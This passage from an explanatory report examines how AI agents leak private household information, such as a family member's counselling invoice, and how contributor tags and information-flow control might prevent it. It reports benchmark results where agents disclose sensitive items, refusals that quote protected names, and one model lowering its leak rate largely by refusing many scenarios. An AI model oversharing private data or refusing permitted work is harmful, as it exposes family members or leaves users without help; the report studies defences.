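| Guo and colleagues | 936 tasks | 12 agents | 32.5% to 94.4% |
| Goel and Gurevych | 117 scenarios | 15 agents | 13.7% to 98.3%, average 67.9% |

In all three tests, an agent could do its tasks well and still leak information. Every agent that Guo and colleagues tested completed at least 93.8 per cent of its tasks, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest leak rate. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate when running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own framework, but leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks in another framework, OpenClaw, so the leak rate also depends on the software around the model. Some models had low rates partly because they did less of what was asked. In Fu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 leaked least but passed on only 53 per cent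 of what recipients needed. In Goel and Gurevych's, GPT-5.4 had a rate of 18.8 per cent partly because it refused 41.9 per cent of the scenarios.

The higher figures come from tests that the researchers deliberately made hard. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something, and they worded the instructions to invite oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. Goel and Gurevych ran an automated search for everyday requests that trial agents completed but leaked information on. They caution that their rates can be used to rank agents but not to estimate how often leaks happen in ordinary use. Fu and colleagues describe no such selection, which may be one reason their rates are lower, although they also tested older models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

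Goel and Gurevych then had two Claude models operate the applications on screen. Many runs reached the step limit before the agent produced anything. Among the runs that did produce something, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 6 of 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, the user asked Opus to check the to-do list and send Nora a quick message with what remained. Opus sent her all 12 items, including ones about the vet and the dry-cleaner. The researchers count this as a leak, though the request could be read as covering every item, since none had been done.

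### Requests that make leaks more likely

Ana asked for "everything for the application" from two places she named. Fu and colleagues tested both features of that request with GPT-5, which had leaked in 27.8 per cent of cases under ordinary instructions. Leaks were considerably more common when the user stressed thoroughness. The rate nearly doubled when the user also pointed the agent to particular sources without first checking them for sensitive material. The agent also passed on less of the needed information.

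The amount of material also matters. As Fu and colleagues raised the number of needed and sensitive items from one of each to 12 of each, GPT-5 leaked in a growing share of cases, although it disclosed a smaller fraction of the sensitive items. A search that returns 40 items from a family's papers gives an agent many chances to disclose one it shouldn't.

Repeating a task makes a leak more likely. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, depending on the agent. Even if Ana's first request doesn't expose Ben's information, the same request next week still might.

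Agents were better at protecting information that looks secret. On average, the agents in Guo and colleagues' test leaked 17.1 per cent of credit card details and 29.4 per cent of US social security numbers, but 76.5 per cent of booking details and 84.7 per cent of personal preferences. They also broke health privacy rules less often than broad data protection rules, which suggests they might take slightly more care with a counselling invoice. They would be less likely to take that care with a bank statement that lists a payment to "Oak Street Practice".

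The two studies that tried privacy instructions on agents writing messages got different results. Goel and Gurevych tested three instructions on three models. One instruction required the agent to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. In runs where the agent didn't refuse, the leak rate fell from 51.7 per cent to between 15.8 and 19.0 per cent, and the agents included the required information more often than before. Fu and colleagues' two instructions lowered GPT-5's leak rate only from 27.8 to about 22 per cent, and the share of needed information it passed on fell from 93 per cent to between 81 and 85 per cent. The studies used different models and cases, so it isn't clear which result a family should expect, but a substantial number of leaks remained in both.

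### From the office to the family drive

Some of these findings probably carry over from offices to households, whose papers are also full of attached private details. A payslip can show sick pay next to the salary, and a bank statement lists every payment alongside the balance. The effects of volume and of asking for thoroughness also seem likely to hold wherever an agent has to pick a few suitable facts out of many.

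These percentages don't transfer to real family drives. All four agent tests use invented people and documents, and three take place largely at work, where job roles help settle who should know what. Gupta and colleagues could label a patient's test results as suitable for the physician but not the transport desk. Spouses have no such roles, so any leak rate for a family drive would depend on the norm the researcher chose.

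The message tests mainly cover what the agent writes to the lender. They count what reaches a third party and allow the user who gave the instruction to see everything, so they leave out Ben's first worry, that the agent will show his invoice to Ana. PiSAs covers exposure between colleagues, but its result depends on who is listed as allowed to know a fact. If the list followed the inbox's permissions, Ana would be on it and showing her the invoice would not count as exposure, but she might not be on a list based on Ben's expectations.

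None of the four agent tests breaks down its results by who contributed the leaked item. In Fu and colleagues' cases, the agent searches a single employee's data, and in Goel and Gurevych's, it fills in a single person's applications. Their leak rates therefore include the user's own secrets, such as a private appointment that the agent mentions to a colleague, which a default for other members' items would not protect. In the household, 16 of the 40 items come from Ben and Mia, but the number of private details in those 16 depends on the family, and Ana's tax returns and bank statements may well contain more than Ben's payslips.

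## How does a contributor tag work, and how does it survive a summary?

None of the products described earlier uses a contributor tag to decide what an agent may reveal, so the working parts have to come from research designs. In Ana's mortgage request, the tag on Ben's invoice would matter at four points:

1. **Writing.** When Ben forwards the invoice to the family inbox, the mail system writes a tag naming him as its contributor.
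2. **Reading.** When Ana's agent retrieves the invoice, the search tool returns the tag with the text.
3. **Deriving.** When the agent uses the invoice to write something new, such as a list of outgoings, software outside the model gives the list a tag that combines the tags of its sources.
4. **Checking.** Before the agent shows the list to Ana, saves it or sends it to the lender, the same software compares the tag with the people who would receive it.

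The check has to allow for tools that both read and send data in one call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. If the software checked only what the agent had read so far, it would approve the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. The paper's system therefore works out what the tag would be after the call and checks that. It then inspects the tool's actual output before the model sees it.

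### What the tag contains

A contributor tag needs to record the contributor's name, how the system identified them, and what people may do with the item.

| Field | Ben's invoice | A scanned letter |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Ben | Unknown |
| Source of that information | Sender's address on the forwarded message | The scanner's account |
| Confidence | High | None |
| Permitted uses | Ben and the health insurer may read it, for a claim | None recorded |
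| Parent items | The practice's original email to Ben | None |

The source and confidence fields are there because the name may be wrong or missing. The permitted uses in the table are ones Ben might choose, though it isn't obvious that the choice should be his. The parent items let the software trace a text back to what it came from, which it would need to do if Ben later changed his mind.

Few existing systems store this much. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. Only 72 of the works dealt with what authorises an agent to act on an item, and only 27 offered any way to undo the effects of a bad record. The survey proposes a similar record, with extra fields for this authority and for the decisions an item has influenced. It also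 warns that a summary can lose the link to its sources and still score well on tests of recall, so a developer who measures only recall won't notice the loss.

### How tags combine

The rules for combining tags come from information-flow control, a branch of computer security. Ordinary access control determines whether a program may open a file. Information-flow control also limits where the contents can go afterwards, by attaching a label to the data and to anything derived from it.

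Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied this to agents at Microsoft. Two of the labels they describe suit a shared drive. One lists everyone who may have contributed to a text, and the other lists everyone who may read it. When a text draws on several sources, the contributors add up, while the readers shrink to those whom every source allows:

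$$C(d) = \bigcup_{i} C(i) \qquad\qquad R(d) = \bigcap_{i} R(i)$$

Here $d$ is the derived text, $i$ runs over its sources, $C$ is the set of contributors and $R$ is the set of permitted readers. The agent may send $d$ to a group only if every member is in $R(d)$.

Suppose the agent writes a page about the family's finances from three items:

| Text | Contributors | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
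| Ana's payslip | Ana | Ana, Ben, the lender |
| Ben's payslip | Ben | Ana, Ben, the lender |
| Letter from Mia's bank | Mia | Ana, Mia |
| **The summary** | Ana, Ben, Mia | Ana |

The agent may show the summary to Ana but can't send it to the lender, for whom it was written. Ben can't read it because of Mia's letter, and Mia can't read it because of her parents' payslips.

A system that stored only the final answer, "Ana", would lack the information to fix this. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) proposed a label that keeps a separate list of readers for each person whose data went into the text. Someone may read the text only if every list allows it. (The paper calls each of these people an owner, but in the household this is the contributor.) Myers and Liskov gave a fuller account three years later in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized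 Label Model*. The summary would carry three lists, one each from Ana, Ben and Mia. Only Ana can read it, as before, but the software can now identify Mia's as the only list without the lender, so she is the person to ask. Mia can add the lender to her own list but can't change Ben's.

### When nobody may read the summary

If the agent adds Ben's counselling invoice to the same summary, nobody will be allowed to read it. Only Ana and Mia may read Mia's letter, and only Ben and the insurer may read the invoice, so nobody may read both. Two of the 40 items are therefore enough to block every reader, whoever may read the other 38.

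Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a recipient is barred, nothing else the agent reads can make that recipient eligible again, since each new item can remove readers but never add any. Language models make the problem worse because software can't reliably determine which of the 40 items shaped a given sentence. Costa and colleagues therefore label a model's output with the combined restrictions of everything the model was given. The invoice's restrictions would apply to the summary even if the summary never mentioned the invoice.

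The family could avoid this by copying the reader lists from the inbox's permissions. Every list would then include Ana, Ben and Mia, so they could always read the result, and the tags would still stop the agent from sending it to the lender without further approval. But the agent could also show Ana the invoice.

This build-up of restrictions is usually called label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it for groups of 5 to 20 agents, without running a language model. In the simulation, an agent that touches sensitive material stays restricted for the rest of the task. Fewer of the task's steps ended up restricted when there were more agents, when agents could contact each other directly, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive steps. A family might therefore have one agent for health papers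 and another for everything else. But even the best arrangement left some steps restricted, and extra connections between agents gave the system more to monitor. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to lift restrictions deliberately.

### Smaller tags and deliberate releases

One remedy is to tag smaller pieces. Costa and colleagues can label each field of a search result separately, and an agent could label each sentence of a summary the same way. A sentence about Ana's salary draws only on her payslip, so it could go to the lender even if the next sentence couldn't. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, checks each item separately before showing it, so one barred item needn't block the rest.

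Contributor tags only work if the software knows which sources each sentence was based on. The safest method is to give the model only those sources. Costa and colleagues' system hides restricted items from the main model behind placeholder names, and a separate model with no access to tools reads them when necessary. Other researchers try to estimate each source's influence instead. *GIF* (2026) measures how strongly each passage of the input affects the output. But if an estimate is too low, the sentence would get a more permissive tag than it should.

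Totals are harder to separate by contributor. If the agent adds up the household's monthly outgoings from Ana's statements, Ben's statements and the invoice, the restrictions on all of those sources apply to the total. Lenders want totals, so splitting the summary into sentences won't remove the restrictions on the part that matters most.

Somebody then has to release the information on purpose, which computer scientists call declassification. Myers and Liskov describe a tax program that combines a customer's figures with the software firm's secret database. At first neither side may read the completed form, because each has restricted its own data. The program then lifts the firm's restriction, as the firm has authorized it to do, and the customer can read the form. Ben could similarly release the amount on his invoice without releasing the rest.

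Kravchenko and colleagues give an agent several ways forward when a check fails:

- **A single approval.** A person or a fixed rule approves one exact action. The tags stay as they were, so another email to the lender would need another approval.
- **A cleaned copy.** A trusted tool produces a version without the sensitive part.
- **A side branch.** A temporary copy of the agent reads the item and returns only an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, or a number within a set range.

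The side branch works well for the invoice, because a field that accepts only a number cannot contain the word "counselling". But the number still reveals something, and Kravchenko and colleagues stress that somebody must separately decide whether a wider audience may see it.

These releases made a large difference in the researchers' tests. On 20 simulated office tasks, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88 per cent of its runs with all the remedies available, 56.5 per cent without side branches, and 35 per cent when refusals no longer came with suggestions for getting past them. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. The researchers designed the tasks to require such recoveries, so the gap may be smaller in everyday use. Still, a family that adopted strict tags without releases should expect many unfinished jobs.

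### Tests of shared memory with tags

The closest working systems are shared memories, where several agents store notes for one another. Gupta and colleagues' shared store, described earlier, relied on an instruction to keep private facts out. Some newer designs attach restrictions to each record instead.

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial service that stores who wrote each note, who may see it and what it came from. They created 50 chains, each four steps deep, in which each note was derived from the one before. The service traced all 50 back correctly and identified the right writer at every step. So a tag can survive repeated rewriting if the software records the source note each time.

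But the same study found that when an agent requested a note directly by its identification number, the service checked only that the agent belonged to the right customer, not that it was allowed to see that note. The operator fixed this during the study. As with the Copilot fault, the label was correct, but one way of retrieving the material did not apply it.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of shared memory on 2,700 invented tasks. In the paper's own design, a new note can be read only by those permitted to read all of its sources. Agents' attempts to read something they shouldn't never succeeded under this design, but 43 per cent succeeded in a version that stored similar details about each note without tracing it back to its sources.

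They also tested their design without the permission check. The share of tasks handled acceptably rose from 95 to 96 per cent because the agents had more information, but every unauthorised read they attempted succeeded. A later check still caught most of the forbidden actions, so someone who looked only at the results would have thought the system had improved. Without the permission check, Ana's agent could read Ben's invoice, even if nothing about it appeared in her application.

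The tests used a small language model and supplied accurate permissions, which a family inbox wouldn't have. MAP-Graph also has two fallback rules that would be risky at home. If the sources have no permitted reader in common, the agent that wrote the note may still read it. In the household that would be Ana's agent, so the requester could open the locked summary. If the sources have no recorded restrictions, as with the two scanned letters, every agent on the task may read the result.

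### Instructions compared with rules in the tool

A system can enforce a tag by telling the model to respect it or by having software act on it before the model sees the item. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared the two methods in a dataspace, where organisations share data under machine-readable contracts. In its example, the contract required the system to anonymise the names of the exporter, producer and recipient of goods in a certificate of origin, which is a trade document.

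In one condition, the system stated this duty in the model's prompt. In another, it controlled which tools the model could see, as some security products do. In the last, software turned the duty into a rule attached to the tool, which removed the names from each result before passing it on.

| How the duty was applied | Protected names reached the model's input | The same test with live models |
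|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | 105 of 105 | 439 of 439 |
| Control over visible tools | 105 of 105 | 439 of 439 |
| Built into the tool call | 0 of 105 | 0 of 439 |

The 105 cases involved no language model. They show what would have entered the model's input. A prompt can't remove anything from a tool's result, so the result in the first row was certain from the start. That row doesn't measure how often a model would then disclose the names.

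In the live trials, when the duty was in the prompt, nine model setups revealed a protected name in 61 of 439 final answers, and 52 of those came from one small open-weight model. Three setups revealed nothing even when the request was designed to extract the names. When the rule was in the tool, no answer revealed a name, and the models completed ordinary requests just as often. So a capable model may well follow an instruction not to mention Ben's invoice, but it will already have read the invoice, and the text may remain in a stored chat or in memory.

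Even a refusal can disclose protected information. In a separate set of 895 trials with the duty only in the prompt, 52 answers leaked a protected name, and 27 of those were refusals that quoted the name. Ana's agent could do the same by telling her that it had left out Ben's counselling invoice for privacy.

The tool's rule depends on accurate labels. Lee and Lee made six edits that moved a field into a less sensitive class without changing the policy text. All six gave someone new access, and a check of the policy text alone missed all of them. They argue that an agent may suggest such changes but should never be able to apply them. Likewise, Ana's agent shouldn't be able to retag Ben's invoice as Ana's.

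### What this means for the text of an email

The tool rule worked because the names were in fields that the software could find. Lee and Lee also tried 16 harder cases, in which the protected information was in free text or a scanned attachment, appeared only in part, or could be worked out from other fields. A simple text search could detect the name in seven of these cases, and the name leaked in all seven, whichever way the system applied the duty. They didn't count the other nine because their search couldn't detect a leak there.

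An email has a few named fields, such as the sender, date and subject line, but most of it is free text, and the reason for Ben's appointment could be anywhere in the body or in an attached PDF. If the rule is to withhold the whole message, a contributor tag on the message is enough, because the software doesn't need to interpret the text. But to show Ana the amount and hide the service, the software has to find the sensitive words first, and the tool rule failed at that step.

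Replies complicate even the simpler rule. If Ana answers Ben's message, her reply may quote all of his, but a tag based on the sender would list only Ana. The parent field can correct this when the mail system records which message she answered. The tag would then list both as contributors, and the reply would keep Ben's restrictions. If Ana pastes his words into a new message, no parent field links it to his.

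The software in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) labels each record according to its source and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When it needs to judge free text, it uses a separate model to compare the proposed text with the protected records. That model never sees the agent's conversation, so nobody can use the conversation to persuade it to skip the check. Across tests in which outsiders tried to extract private information, between 0 and 3.3 per cent of protected items leaked. The agent completed 72.4 per cent of its harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent under the best of the other defences.

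That is good evidence for checking what Ana's agent sends to the lender. It is weaker evidence for checking what the agent shows Ana, because Shim and colleagues assume the agent is allowed to read everything and the danger comes from people outside. The comparison also depends on a model's judgement, which may miss less obvious clues such as the payment to "Oak Street Practice".

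## How reliable is the record of who contributed an item?

Most of the designs in the previous section started with tags that already named the right contributor. In a family's drive or inbox, software would have to take the name from whatever the storage or mail service recorded when the item arrived. Those records are kept for other purposes, such as deciding who may delete a file or where a reply should go, and often omit the contributor.

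### Files in a Google shared drive

In an ordinary shared folder, each file has a personal owner, usually whoever uploaded it, so software could treat the owner as the contributor and be right most of the time. In a Google shared drive, the owner fields are empty because the drive itself owns the files, as Google's *Shared drive versus My Drive API differences* explains. Another field identifies the user who shared a file, but Google sets it only when someone receives access to that particular item. Ana, Ben and Mia would have access to the whole drive, so the field would normally be blank. Google does record who moved a file to the bin, so it is easier to identify who deleted a payslip than who added it.

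That leaves the last editor, the revision history and the activity log.

The last editor is easy to look up but often isn't the contributor. If Ben uploads a spreadsheet of household bills and Ana corrects one figure, she becomes its last editor, and a rule based on the last editor would treat the whole spreadsheet as hers. The last-editor field is also empty if the last person to change the item hadn't signed in, according to a copy of Google's documentation that Debian, a free operating system, distributes.

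A file's revision history lists its versions and who made them, so the oldest version should show the contributor's name. For uploaded files such as PDFs and photos, according to Google's *Manage file revisions*, Drive always keeps the current version but typically deletes old ones after 30 days, or sooner if a file has 100 of them. Ben's name therefore stays on a payslip that nobody replaces, but if Ana uploads a straighter scan over it, his version may be gone a month later. Only people who can edit a file can see its history, so an agent working for someone with read-only access couldn't check.

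For documents written in Google's own editors, Drive may merge several edits into one version, according to Google's *Changes and revisions overview*. The list of versions that software receives may also omit older ones, so its first entry may not be the oldest version, according to *Method*, Google's reference page for that list. A developer who built a history tool for Google Forms reported on hawksey.info that when several people edited a form within about 20 minutes, the history seemed to name the first of them as the last editor. This is one person's observation about one type of file, but a family filling in a form together would be in the same situation.

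The activity log comes closest to recording the contributor. According to Google's *Create*, the log records whether someone started a file from scratch, uploaded it or copied it from an existing file. For an upload, the contributor is the person who uploaded the file. For a copy, the log also identifies the original, so software could trace a copied payslip back to Ben's upload. But the log doesn't always identify a person. Google's *Actor* also lists anonymous users, administrators, automatic system events and accounts acting on behalf of others, and Google has separate values for unknown users and for people who have since deleted their accounts.

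Organisations have a fuller audit log, which only administrators can search. It normally gives the email address of whoever uploaded a file. According to Google's *Drive log events*, the log doesn't cover all activity, most events appear only for files owned by users with certain paid editions, and people outside the organisation often appear as anonymous. GAT Labs' *Show Event Activity on Files, Folders or Shared Drives Across Google Drive* says entries are kept for six months. An employer could therefore look up who uploaded a contract last month, but probably not who uploaded one a year ago. A family using personal accounts has no administrator's log.

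### OneDrive, SharePoint and Dropbox

Microsoft keeps a better record of who created a file. Every file in OneDrive or in SharePoint (its storage for teams) has a "created by" field that can identify the user, device and application that created it. A separate field records the last editor, and both fields are read-only. If Ben puts a payslip in Ana's folder and she later renames the file, the service can still show Ben as its creator. Microsoft's *shared resource type* adds fields for the owner of a shared item and the person who shared it.

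Dropbox records who uploaded a file but doesn't share this with other companies' software. In *Know uploaded by user of a file and folder*, a developer, deepsavani, asked how an application could find out who had uploaded a file, since Dropbox's own website shows it. A Dropbox moderator replied that the public API doesn't return the original creator and logged the question as a feature request. An outside agent can get the last editor of a file in a shared folder, but this field becomes empty if that person deletes their account, according to Dropbox's *DBFILESFileSharingInfo*.

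| Service | Who first added the file | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google shared drive | Activity log only | No personal owner; the log may not identify a person |
| OneDrive and SharePoint | A "created by" field on each file | Imports can replace the name |
| Dropbox | Visible on the website, unavailable to outside software | Only the last editor is available, and only in shared folders |

An agent could therefore tag OneDrive files fairly well with the existing fields. In a Google shared drive, it would have to check the activity log, preferably when the file arrives, and keep its own record of the result.

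### Mail

An email always seems to have a contributor because there is a name at the top. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the standard for how messages are laid out, provides two fields for recording who contributed a message. From is for the author, and Sender is for whoever transmits the message. If a secretary sends a letter for a manager, the manager's address goes in From and the secretary's in Sender. If one person does both, the message should have no Sender field.

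An email's From and Sender fields don't prove who wrote or sent it. Bernstein, a cryptographer who has written mail software, warns that readers can't assume From contains anything useful. He also points out that an early version of the standard defined Sender as the "authenticated identity" of whoever sent the message, whereas its successor requires only that person's mailbox.

Shared mailboxes make the author harder to identify. In Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, an organisation can let someone send on behalf of a mailbox, which shows recipients both the person's name and the mailbox's, or send as the mailbox, which shows only the mailbox's name. Support desks have good reason to prefer the second, because customers want a reply from "Support" and needn't know who was on shift. But every message sent this way appears to come from the same contributor, so software that reads only the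 message can't identify which colleague wrote it.

The mailbox's audit log can identify the colleague if auditing is on and everyone signs in separately. It is also the only record of which delegate opened, moved or deleted a message, because these actions don't add a name to the message. An administrator can search the log, but an agent with a delegate's ordinary permissions usually can't.

Forwarding matters more for Ben's invoice, because where his name appears depends on how the message reached the family inbox.

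| How the invoice reached the family inbox | Address in From | Where Ben's address appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ben pressed "Forward" | Ben's | In From |
| Ben used a "resend" or "redirect" command | The practice's | In a separate Resent-From field |
| A rule in Ben's mailbox forwarded it automatically | Usually the practice's | Perhaps only in the delivery details |
| The practice wrote to the family address | The practice's | Nowhere, unless the bill mentions him |

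In the first case, the standard treats the forwarded message as a new message from Ben, so a tag based on From would be right. In the second, the standard requires a Resent-From field but describes it as informational and bars software from using it for automatic actions such as replies. Designers of a tagging system would have to decide whether reading the field to set a privacy rule counts as such an action. In the third, a rule based on From would assign the invoice to a practice that isn't a member of the family, and nobody would ask Ben about it.

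The parent field described earlier only partly helps with replies that quote someone else. The mail standard recommends but doesn't require that replies identify the message they answer, so some won't.

Many mail services also add a DKIM signature. The sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server checks the signature against a public key published by the signing domain, such as gmail.com. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) defines the signature as a way for a domain to accept some responsibility for a message, and keeps the signer's identity separate from that of the supposed author. If Ben and Mia both use Gmail, their messages can carry valid signatures from the same domain. Checking the signature may expose a stranger pretending to write from Ben's address, but it can't establish whether Ben wrote the message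 or Mia wrote it on his unlocked phone.

### The right account and the wrong person

Even a complete record identifies only an account, which someone other than its owner may have been using. This is probably common at home. In *She'll just grab any device that's closer* (2016), Matthews and colleagues found that household members commonly shared devices and accounts, including phones they considered personal, largely because it was convenient and they trusted each other. In *Normal and Easy* (2019), Song and colleagues found that sharing accounts at work was a norm rather than an occasional workaround, and that people who did it struggled to tell who had done what. Both studies looked at sharing in general, so they don't measure how often files carry the wrong person's name.

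Suppose the family laptop is always signed in to Ana's account and Ben uses it to upload his bank statements. The service correctly records an upload from Ana's account, so a rule about other members' items treats Ben's statements as hers. The error favours whoever set up the shared device, and that person may well be the one who later gives an agent access to the whole drive.

The record is less misleading when an item comes from a scanner. The scanner's account sent the two letters to the drive, and no member is called "Scanner", so software can at least recognise that the contributor is unknown.

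Bulk imports can make the contributor record wrong for a whole archive. Manishankar T S (2024), in *Is it possible to replace 'SharePoint App' with our username*, described moving files out of SharePoint and later restoring them. The restored files listed "SharePoint App" as both creator and last editor. Three programming methods failed to put the users' names back, and the accepted answer was that the fields are read-only. That restriction normally stops people from tampering with the creator's name, but here it also stopped them from correcting it.

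Other import tools have similar defaults. Cloudiway, which moves files between Google Drive, OneDrive and SharePoint, makes its migration account the author of every file unless the customer supplies a table matching old users to new ones. Quest describes an option that assigns files from all missing users to one existing account. If that account belongs to a real administrator, a former employee's files will appear to be the administrator's. This is worse than having no name because nothing looks wrong. *How does SharePoint Migration Tool map users from file shares?* (Anonymous, 2021) reported that Microsoft's own tool seemed to use the person signed in to the computer and ignore the author stored inside each Office document.

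Matching people before an import prevents much of this. Microsoft's migration tool looks users up in the organisation's directory by default. A family copying an old hard disk into a new drive has no such directory, so whichever parent does the copying will probably be recorded as the contributor of everyone's papers.

Parents also upload papers for their children. If Ana photographs Mia's payslips and saves them to the drive, the tag correctly identifies Ana as their contributor. A contributor rule still doesn't protect Mia, whose wages the payslips show, because it depends only on who added them.

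### Text that an agent wrote

Agents can also make the recorded name misleading, because they write files as well as read them. Ana's agent works through her account, so if it saves a summary of the mortgage papers in the drive, the service will normally show Ana as the creator. She may never have read the summary, and half its figures may come from Ben's payslips. The combined tags described earlier would keep Ben's name attached, but an ordinary drive doesn't store them.

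Some services record the software as well as the person. Google's audit log for administrators can show an app's name and identification number, and it flags requests that an app made for a user under an organisation-wide permission. It also lists an app reading a file separately from a person opening it. It does this for Gemini only when Gemini reads something other than the file the user already has open in Drive on the web. By contrast, the version record in Google's *REST Resource* has a field for the last user who changed a file but none for an app, so it can't separate what Ana typed from what her agent wrote.

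Microsoft's identity record for each action has separate fields for a user and an application, so a file could show both Ana and the agent she used. The user field is optional, however, so an agent with its own account could leave a file with no person's name on it. For a contributor rule, that file would be like the scanned letters.

Saboia Moreira and Sweet (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, propose always recording both the person who contributed an item and the agent that person worked through. They built a template for project notes that several people and their coding agents maintain. Each log entry must begin with a line naming the person and the agent, in the form "by Ana via Claude Code". The agent must copy the person's name from the settings of git, a program that tracks changes to files, and may not make one up. The template also saves each entry as a separate change, so anybody can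 later look up when it was added and under which name.

This remedy is easy to add, and it would help with Ana's summary because another agent could see that software wrote it and check its sources before sharing it. Saboia Moreira and Sweet argue that the line solves the problem of crediting work to the right author "by construction", but that goes too far, because Git accepts whatever name someone types into its settings. If Ben set up the program on the family laptop, Ana's work would appear as "by Ben via Claude Code". A drive could take the name from the signed-in account instead, which is harder to fake but brings back the problem of shared logins.

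### If one tag in ten is wrong

The effect of such errors on Ana's mortgage request is easy to estimate. Suppose the agent shows Ana the items tagged with her name and withholds those tagged with Ben's or Mia's. Of the 38 items with a recorded contributor, 22 are Ana's and 16 are Ben's or Mia's. If a share $e$ of the tags is wrong, and every wrong tag on Ben's and Mia's items names Ana, the expected numbers are:

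$$\text{items exposed} = 16e \qquad\qquad \text{items needlessly withheld} = 22e$$

If one tag in ten is wrong, the agent exposes about 1.6 items and needlessly withholds 2.2. If the errors are independent, the chance of exposing at least one item at an error rate of $e$ is $1-(1-e)^{16}$.

| Share of tags that are wrong | Items exposed | Ana's items withheld | Chance of at least one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
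| 1% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 15% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 56% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 81% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 4.4 | 97% |

These rates are assumptions. The rate might be below 1 per cent in a OneDrive folder whose members all use their own accounts, and far above 20 per cent in a drive restored from a backup.

Most exposures would be harmless, because most of Ben's and Mia's items are payslips and bank papers that may belong in the application anyway. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the counselling invoice has a one in ten chance of reaching Ana. That protects Ben much better than an agent that shows her everything, though he might have expected a privacy default to be more reliable.

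The exposure figures are also at the high end, because a wrong tag on Ben's item could name Mia, and the agent would still withhold the item. If half of the wrong tags on Ben's and Mia's items swap their names, the agent exposes only 0.8. Under a default that asks or notifies, the same mistake would send Mia a message about her father's counselling bill.

Ana is unlikely to spot wrong tags by counting her items. With perfect tags, she would get 22. With one in ten wrong, she would get an average of 19.8 of her own and 1.6 of the others', or 21.4 in total. She might notice a missing tax return because the lender asks for it, but Ben has no such prompt to discover that she received his invoice.

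The errors would probably come in batches. If Ben uploaded a year's statements in one afternoon while the laptop was signed in as Ana, they would all be recorded under Ana's name. Most requests might then expose nothing, but an occasional one would expose a great deal. Spot checks are less reassuring as a result, since a family could check five recent items, find them all correct and miss the bad batch. Batched errors are also easier to repair, because correcting one upload session could fix a dozen tags.

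### Items with no known contributor

This calculation leaves out the two scanned letters, because whether the software shows them depends entirely on its rule for unknown contributors. A developer may set that rule by accident. Software told to withhold everything that isn't tagged "Ana" will withhold the letters, while software told to withhold only items tagged with another member's name will show them. The two instructions are easy to confuse because they sound alike and give the same result for the other 38 items.

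Suppose one letter is from Ben's doctor and the other is from Ana's employer, confirming her salary for the lender. There are at least five possible rules:

| Rule for unknown contributors | Letter from Ben's doctor | Letter from Ana's employer |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the item as the requester's | Ana sees it | Ana sees it |
| Treat it as another member's | Withheld | Withheld |
| Treat it as the owner's | Ana sees it if she owns the file | Ana sees it if she owns the file |
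| Guess from the contents | Probably withheld | Probably shown |
| Hold it until a member claims it | Withheld until Ben claims it, and afterwards | Withheld until Ana claims it |

If the agent treats items with no known contributor as the requester's, Ana gets a complete application but Ben gets no protection. The agent also reveals more when a service records less about who contributed what. A drive that lost all its contributor names in an import would have no working privacy default, even though the setting still appeared to be on.

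Withholding items whose contributor is unknown is safer for Ben, but it leaves the letter about Ana's salary out of her application. This is a small problem if the agent tells her that it left out two scans with no recorded contributor, because she can open them herself. She would then see the doctor's letter, but because she chose to look. After a bad import, though, the same rule could withhold nearly everything, and Ana would probably switch it off.

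When the record doesn't show who contributed an item, the item's owner is a poor substitute. In the family inbox the owner would always be Ana, and in a Google shared drive items have no personal owner.

Guessing from the contents would probably work for these two letters, since each is likely to have an addressee at the top. But the agent would have to read both letters, and it would identify the person a letter concerns, who may not be the person who scanned it. That may be more useful to know when the letter is from a doctor, but a bill addressed to "The Householder" doesn't identify anyone. A system that guesses should record low confidence, so that nobody later mistakes the guess for a fact from the storage service.

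Asking members to claim their scans gives the best record but takes work. A list showing only the date and time of each scan might be enough for Ben to recognise his letter without Ana seeing its contents. If he doesn't remember it, somebody has to open the scan. Each item has to be claimed once, so this suits a family with a few scans better than an office with ten thousand imported files.

The best response to Ana's request seems to be to withhold both letters and tell her so, because only 2 of the 40 items are affected and she can easily check them. For future scans, the family could avoid the problem by giving each person a separate scan folder, which would indicate the likely contributor if the person scanning presses the right button.

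## Should the contributor, the owner or the person described decide?

Even a flawless record shows only who added an item, and that person may not have the best claim to decide what an agent does with it. For example, Ben forwarded the counselling invoice to the inbox, and Ana uploaded a school report on Mia to the drive. Ben also uploaded a statement for his and Ana's joint bank account, which the lender has asked for.

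| Item | Contributor | Owner | Person described | If Ana's agent withholds other contributors' items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling invoice | Ben | Ana | Ben | Ben keeps his privacy |
| School report | Ana | Ana | Mia | Mia gets no protection |
| Joint bank statement | Ben | Ben | Ana and Ben | Ana can't get a record of her own account |

Suppose Ana also asks her agent to email the family's news to Mia's grandparents. The agent would treat the school report as Ana's and might quote the grades, and Mia would have no say.

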